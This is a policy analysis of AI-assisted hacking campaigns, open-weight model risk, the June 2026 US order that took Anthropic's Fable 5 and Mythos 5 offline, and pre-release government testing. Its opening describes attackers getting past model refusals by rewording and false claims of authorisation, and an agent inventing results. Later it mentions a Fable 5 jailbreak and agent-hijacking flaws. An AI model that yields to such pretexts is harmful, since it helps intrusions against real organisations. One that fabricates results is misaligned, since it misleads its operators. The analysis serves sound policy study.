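Two of the best-documented AI-assisted hacking campaigns relied on closed models. In one, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the group convinced the agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

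In the other campaign, one hacker with little apparent skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren describes how investigators reconstructed the campaign from files on a server the hacker had used. The hacker gave vague instructions and said the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker got the model to continue by using milder wording and repeating that the work was authorised.

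These cases count against Saxe's expectation that attackers will avoid monitored services. The first group could have used Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, where no American company would have seen what it was doing. Stricter limits might have stopped the second hacker, who would have struggled to pass as an authorised tester under a programme that checks registrations and certificates.

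But known cases are skewed towards closed models, because developers can detect abuse of their own services while nobody monitors a model on a criminal's private server. Both campaigns also relied on models released before 2026, when open-weight alternatives were worse and closed models had looser filters. Uren thinks the second hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

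Running the strongest open-weight models is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each, far more memory than a desktop computer has. But a criminal can rent the hardware, and the price is not a major obstacle. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

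### The months after GLM-5.3

Both sides could check their predictions once GLM-5.3's weights were released, about two weeks after the model was announced in August. Fasano and colleagues considered it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. They defended Anthropic's restricted release as a head start for defenders, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from GLM-5.3.

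Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release. Lambert wrote that even if Mythos Preview's weights had been accidentally released in April, the outcome would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but as an acceleration of existing trends. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert also conceded that "fine" understated the expensive work ahead for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence.

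It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from these months. A rush of disclosures could mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders do. The quiet September doesn't settle the matter in Lambert's favour either. Supporters of the head start would also have predicted a quiet month, because Glasswing partners had by then spent about five months fixing flaws.

The December result means that refusing to let Mythos 5 help with attacks like those on the simulated network protects much less than it did in June, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is now free to download. Limits on newer and stronger models still keep some capabilities from attackers. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. A sensible policy would loosen the limits on each capability as open-weight models reach it, and keep the strictest checks for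 what only the newest closed models can do.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

If open-weight models undermine the limits on closed ones, regulators could restrict them too, but the rule would have to take effect before release. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, monitor users or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. The European Commission has the power to order a recall, but that would do little about copies already on private computers.

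Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. At the invented rate of 12% a month, defenders would fix only about 62 of the 1,000 flaws in two weeks. A mandatory delay of several months would achieve more, but only if other developers didn't release a similar model in the meantime.

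An American ban on publishing powerful weights would face the same difficulty. On December 3 Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If their hacking abilities differ in the same way, blocking Ergo would not hold back an attacker who can download Kimi. The ban would hold attackers back only if it stopped an American company from publishing a model better than the best Chinese one.

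Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, even though attackers would use them, because Western companies might otherwise run much of their infrastructure on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. Those models would execute commands on the companies' servers. Saxe thinks this risk "dramatically outweighs" the help to attackers but doesn't quantify either. A joint American and Chinese limit would avoid the problem, but Saxe considers that unrealistic because the two countries have cooperated poorly on other issues. Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer shares some of the concern about attackers, though it still published the weights.

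Researchers would lose a lot under a ban on open-weight models. Some safety research requires examining or altering a model's parameters, but closed models normally return only answers. AISI says some of its work on model transparency depends on open weights. Open weights also let an organisation keep confidential data on its own machines, adapt a model to a specialised task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Hugging Face needed to keep its data private when it analysed its attack logs. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a partial hedge for countries that could lose access to American models, as US allies did in June.

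A ban on future open-weight releases would leave today's models in circulation. Criminals and safety researchers could keep using them, but the researchers would be studying increasingly outdated systems. Their findings might not hold for the newest closed models, which most need study.

The case for restricting weights may be stronger in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking, and that the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. Software defenders can patch hundreds of flaws in a six-month head start, but vaccine developers would need much longer to prepare for a new virus and might not know which one to prepare for.

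## What happened when two models were forced offline in June 2026?

Companies chose most of the limits described so far, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one that left the public without Anthropic's newest model for almost three weeks. The order was an export control that formally restricted only who could use two models, but in practice it forced both offline.

### Three days on the market

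On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Project Glasswing partners. The US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told Washington about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

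On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

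Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

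After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported the decision on June 26. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back online the next day.

| Who could use the models? | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | From July 1 |
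|---|---|---|---|
| The general public, including Americans (Fable 5) | No | No | Yes |
| Approved US institutions and their foreign employees (Mythos 5) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's own foreign employees | No | Mythos 5 only | Yes |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad (Mythos 5) | No | No | Not yet; talks continued |

So for a few days, a foreign engineer at an approved company could use the less restricted model, while an American programmer working at home could not use the filtered one.

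### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For this purpose, a foreign national is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply just by blocking users in other countries, because it also had to deny access to foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German engineer in Boston.

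Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also use its models without an Anthropic account. The Boston engineer might use a coding tool that sends requests to Fable 5 in the background, in which case Anthropic sees only the toolmaker's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could affect internal tools, autonomous agents and anything else that sent requests to the models. Because it faced criminal penalties that evening, Anthropic had little choice but to cut off all users.

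The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that the restriction might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The June 26 letter avoided the nationality problem by approving named organisations together with their foreign employees. Commerce could probably have done something similar on June 12, at least for American Glasswing partners, since Anthropic already knew who they were. The public would still have lost Fable 5, but many defenders would have been spared the two-week interruption.

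It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce might reply that a foreign company can collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train a copy, which is known as distillation. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but pointed out that in January the House had felt the need to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

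### What the administration feared

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick said the danger was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He didn't explain which military uses the models made possible, or why a risk from a few countries required cutting off citizens of all countries.

David Sacks gave a fuller account the next day, writing that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*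 (2026) also reports his complaint that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor later reported that the concern involved partners with close ties to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Outsiders had already gained access to the restricted model once, in April. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak with the company, and that it blocks use of its products from inside China.

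Officials also responded to the complaint that they had singled out one company. One told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration so that national security agencies could prepare. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, denied in July that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order. He told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the danger of letting the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

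There was a reasonable argument for withdrawing Fable 5 quickly. Only its filters kept the public from using most of Mythos's hacking ability, so officials who heard of one way around them might have worried about how many more there were. That argument didn't apply to Mythos 5, because Glasswing partners already had it with fewer safeguards and a jailbreak for Fable gave them nothing new. The fear of Chinese access would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, but it would more easily justify cutting off a suspect partner than cutting off all of them.

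### Weaker models could do the same

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws shown in the demonstration the company had seen as minor and previously known. Anthropic also said it knew of no jailbreak of the model that had led to harm.

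Anthropic then tested the claim and reported on June 30 that three weaker models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did not deprive attackers of the ability described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic was defending its main product and preparing for a stock market listing, so its tests would be weak evidence on their own. A few outsiders also assessed the findings. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. She considered the government's response "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reached a similar view after reviewing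 an analysis of the research. However, Anthropic had brought Moussouris in to assess the report and given her the copy she read, and Amazon wouldn't discuss its conversations with officials.

Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed by Sunday, June 14, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, and the total later reached nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Some signatories worked for companies that had just lost a useful tool, and probably few had seen Amazon's report. Still, the signatories wanted Fable 5 back even though their own employers would suffer if it really did help attackers.

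The two sides' accounts of June 12 agree more than they seem to. Anthropic's officials told the administration that the finding was minor and left the model up until the order arrived. Sacks called this a refusal to put safety first. Whether he was right depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence on that favours Anthropic. The suspicion about Chinese access is much harder to judge, because officials haven't published anything outsiders could use to test it.

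### What users lost

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the shutdown did. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task because they had built the models into their systems, but they don't count those businesses or estimate their losses. Published vulnerability counts would not measure the harm reliably either, because companies often disclose a flaw weeks or months after finding it.

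The direct damage may have been modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. At the invented repair rate of 12% a month used earlier, a complete 18-day halt to repairs would leave open about 74 out of 1,000 flaws that defenders would otherwise have fixed. The true effect was probably smaller, because defenders could keep using older tools and many already had more flaws than they could patch.

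The ban affected some defenders more than others. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. The institutions approved on June 26 were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its other partners when Fable 5 returned. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the Pentagon and other US agencies reportedly kept using Anthropic's most advanced models throughout the first days of the ban.

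Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter that produced more false positives in routine coding, and these lasted longer than the shutdown. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But if Anthropic is right that far weaker models can do the same thing, this jailbreak would score at or near zero on the company's own severity scale. In that case, the filter interrupted programmers more often for almost no protection.

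Security leaders worried that, in the longer term, developers would remove useful abilities to avoid a similar order. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The July filter was a step in that direction. But in September Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so the precedent has been less restrictive than he feared.

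### Allies find out that access can end overnight

The European Commission lost access to Anthropic's latest models soon after gaining it. The Commission said the models offered significant benefits for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the administration's aims because it cut off foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their defences.

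The US government had been encouraging that kind of use. Its strategy after Mythos Preview was to fix as many flaws as possible before rivals had similar models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* explains. A flaw in a European hospital's network or a Japanese supplier's software can also harm American companies that do business with them, so cutting off allies worked against this strategy even if only American interests are considered.

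Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers' contracts usually offer no remedy for a shutdown ordered by a government. They add that companies' continuity plans hadn't allowed for such a shutdown, in which the supplier hasn't failed and can't fix the problem.

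They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its own system and China built another. Together these three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. The comparison explains well why promises of future access may not reassure allies. It is weaker as a forecast, because a navigation system does much the same job for decades, whereas a national AI model can fall behind within months and most countries could not afford to keep up.

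A foreign hospital or bank cannot know whether the next order will exempt it. The June 26 exemptions did little to reduce that uncertainty, because they went to American institutions and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

### OpenAI gets a request

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model for hacking and security work. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners and share their names with officials. About 20 customers were approved at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

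OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. OpenAI went along with the request as the quickest route to a general release, which it expected within weeks, but objected to such a process becoming permanent, saying it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

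This intervention was milder than the one against Anthropic. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, and OpenAI planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. But everyone outside the group, including defenders, had to wait longer for access, and that delay is easy to overlook because no service was shut down.

No law required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline. One person familiar with the Anthropic dispute had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, without a law or any oversight. Kessler more or less confirmed the pressure in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward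 under June's voluntary review framework. He replied that companies now knew the government had tools to limit the spread of their models.

### What Washington gained

The administration's intervention did bring some benefit. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had built a filter against the reported technique, and CAISI had tested it along with the older safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both sets "extraordinarily strong". That finding is reassuring about Fable 5 but awkward for the government, because it suggests the safeguards in place on June 12 were already good. Officials may not have known this when they issued the order, in which case a few days of testing beforehand might have made it unnecessary.

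Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for joint research. These commitments could matter more than the filter, because they might let officials find the next problem before a launch. But the company had already worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the order expanded an existing arrangement. Anthropic also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began creating a team to monitor reports around the clock, which would at least make the company less likely to be caught unprepared.

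Developers that wanted to avoid the same treatment could learn from the settlement that they should cooperate, but not how good their safeguards had to be. Lutnick said his department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. He also kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported.

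### Would a published rule have done the same?

Opponents of regulation can cite June as proof that a government with the power to stop a model will misuse that power, and the evidence partly supports them. Officials acted within a day of Amazon's call and gave Anthropic no written explanation of the technical problem. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it for refusing to allow certain military uses. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

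But most of the damage came from features that a published rule need not have. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. A law could settle these points in advance. It could require officials to check whether existing models have the same capability, give the developer a deadline for repairs, and let vetted defenders keep their access in the meantime. Under such a law, Amazon's report might well have led to a new filter without a shutdown.

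The United States had no option between private pressure and an emergency ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants to fill that gap with a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies. Anthropic also wants a legal process. Even on the night of the shutdown, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

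Even a clear, published law would repeatedly take models offline if it required developers to withdraw any model with a known jailbreak, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. A workable rule would also need a threshold for how much a jailbreak must add to what attackers can already do. Secrecy and haste made the June shutdown worse, but a public rule without that threshold could have had the same result.

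We can learn much less from the case about the laws most developers face. California's disclosure law did not cause the shutdown or give anyone the power to prevent it, and the EU could not yet enforce its rules. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler told Congress the controls were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. At the same hearing, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

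## What does government testing before release cost and add?

Government testing is meant to prevent surprises by letting officials learn what a model can do before the public has it. American and British officials both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but the US government still forced it offline three days later.

The testing is voluntary in both countries. In 2026 the Trump administration added a formal review process and a set of company pledges, but kept most of the review's details secret.

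### What the testers get to see

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified facilities. The agreements also cover testing after release.

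Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. But to learn whether the public will be able to get around the safeguards, testers have to attack the version that the developer plans to release. Testing Fable 5 without its filters would have shown that it could write exploits, which Anthropic already knew, but only an attack on the filters could have revealed Amazon's jailbreak.

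The best public evidence that government testing leads companies to change their systems dates from 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after getting early access to it. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said it had redesigned part of its safeguards because of one jailbreak that government testers found.

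In all these cases, testers improved the safeguards on products that the companies were going to sell anyway. Neither CAISI nor AISI can block a release. CAISI has published the results of only some of its evaluations, so it is hard to tell how typical these cases are. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

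### The order of June 2

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies to design a review process within 60 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides this with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
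2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though some press reports described them as a wait before public release. If the government uses the full 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for four weeks, a bank on the partner list waits 30 days and the public waits 58. The order contains no criteria for choosing the partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out.

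The benchmark covers only hacking, so the process would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses. Keeping such a benchmark classified makes sense, since a developer could train its model to do badly on a published test. But it also prevents a developer from working out in advance whether the process will cover its next model, so the developer has to ask.

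The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This only prevents agencies from using the section as their authority. They can still rely on other laws, and the Commerce Department used export law ten days later.

The main dispute while officials were drafting the order was over how long the government's window should last. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

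No company faces a penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers that do so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

Other parts of the order could help defenders directly. Agencies were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Many reported flaws still have no patch, so the clearinghouse may be more useful to a small hospital than the review of new models. The White House launched it in mid-July, about two weeks late, and the Congressional Research Service warned that its funding was unclear.

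### A framework that few people have read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the review framework, but it did not release the document or the measures used in testing, or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through the framework with companies in Washington the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those present (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

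Outsiders know about the framework mainly from the order and unnamed officials. Semafor reported that it would probably mirror the reviews already under way. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department manages these reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So the NSA's director decides which models count, while the Commerce Department runs the reviews. The public doesn't know what a reviewer does after finding a serious problem, or whether a developer can contest the finding.

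In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

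The argument about large companies is persuasive. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, but smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the discussions, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). A start-up that hasn't seen the framework can't judge whether taking part would take a week or a month. The administration said in June that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Publishing everything except the benchmark questions and the exact threshold would make that claim easier to believe and give attackers very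 little information.

### The September accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

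The signatories did not agree on dates until December. By December 31, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reports a year later.

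| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other US agencies | Capabilities and risks relevant to national security | Before and after release |
| June order's framework | The NSA's director decides which models count; Commerce manages reviews | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| September accord | A company team, a hired auditor and a board committee | The company's internal controls | Auditor hired by December 31; no date for finishing |
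| British testing | AISI | Capabilities and safeguards | Usually before release |

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete. Curi reports that Kupor and others think the voluntary accord's audits and reports to boards create serious obligations under securities law. Presumably, a company that misled its investors about an audit could be sued. That might deter false statements, but it gives a company no reason to set demanding standards, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had met standards that were far too low.

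The accord shouldn't delay releases much, because none of its deadlines applies to a particular model. For the same reason, it might not catch a dangerous model before launch.

### Thirty days in a 75-day cycle

The best evidence of a delay is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company in June to limit the launch, the first time the US government had asked an American developer to do so before a release. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of customers on June 26 and to everyone on July 9. If it would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26, the public waited 13 extra days.

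Officials and reporters disagree about who decided on the wider release of GPT-5.6. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites a report that the Commerce Department approved it after more government testing. Techopedia says Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing was up to the companies. That is formally correct, but a developer that had just seen Fable 5 go offline was unlikely to release a model without the government's approval.

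Thirteen days is short, but companies now release frontier models in quick succession. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 75 days after the general release of GPT-5.6. A 30-day hold would take up 40% of that time. The 90 days in the May draft would have been longer than the gap between the two releases, so OpenAI could have had GPT-6 Sol ready before officials finished with GPT-5.6.

If every model were held for 30 days, new models would arrive as often as before, but each would reach users 30 days later. With a new model every 75 days, users would be one model behind for 30 of every 75 days. This is a minor loss for an accountant, but for cyber defenders the loss depends on how much better the new model is. If they fixed 8% of known flaws a month with the old model and 12% with the new one, a 30-day wait would leave about 40 more of every 1,000 flaws open.

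The wait may also use up part of the defenders' head start. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability, so a 30-day wait equals between a seventh and a quarter of the gap. If Chinese developers are progressing independently, the wait doesn't delay their competing open-weight models, and defenders have less time to prepare. The loss is smaller if those developers rely on copying the answers of released American models, because the wait then delays them too.

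All these figures count the full length of the government's review as delay, but the actual delay will often be shorter because officials can test a model while its developer is still running its own checks. Google, for example, said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, apparently without any dispute over timing. Officials could further reduce the delay for vetted defenders by letting them start work on the first day of the review. The order instead gives the government access first, which makes sense if officials think even the trusted partners might leak the model, but it delays those partners by up to a month.

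### Keeping the British testers waiting

The government may spend part of its time with a model using it instead of testing it. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Early access gives American agencies a head start, which has some value because their networks hold a lot of sensitive data.

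The request also nearly left both countries without a second opinion. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it covered models the two companies launched on September 22, and AISI usually tests new models before release. AISI has years of experience and publishes more of its results than CAISI, so leaving it out made the testing worse without making it noticeably faster. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a British newspaper.

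### Could testing have prevented the June shutdown?

More time would probably not have been enough. Officials in two countries had looked at Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past its filters within two days of it. Users can word a request in endless ways, so even a few dozen careful testers will miss some of the wordings that millions of users find.

A long hold could have kept Fable 5 from the public for longer than the shutdown did. If a 30-day review had started on June 9, the day Anthropic launched the model, the trusted partners would have received it on July 9, and the public would have received it no earlier. In reality, the public had the model for three days in June and got it back on July 1. A hold would, however, have spared businesses the sudden interruption, because nobody would yet have built Fable 5 into their systems.

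Earlier testing could have helped more by giving officials something to compare Amazon's report with. Anthropic later found that three weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. CAISI had tested dozens of models and could have run the same comparison, possibly within a day or two. If it had, officials would have had good reason to ask for a better filter and leave the model online.

The comparison would help only if officials had to act on it, and nobody outside the process knows whether the framework requires that. If it doesn't, officials will learn a lot about each model in the 30 days without giving much assurance about how the government will use that information. The suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group is a separate problem, because testing a model can't show whether its users are trustworthy.

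### Researchers without an invitation

Amazon got the government to act within a day of its phone call. An independent researcher with the same jailbreak would have had less influence and taken a greater personal risk.

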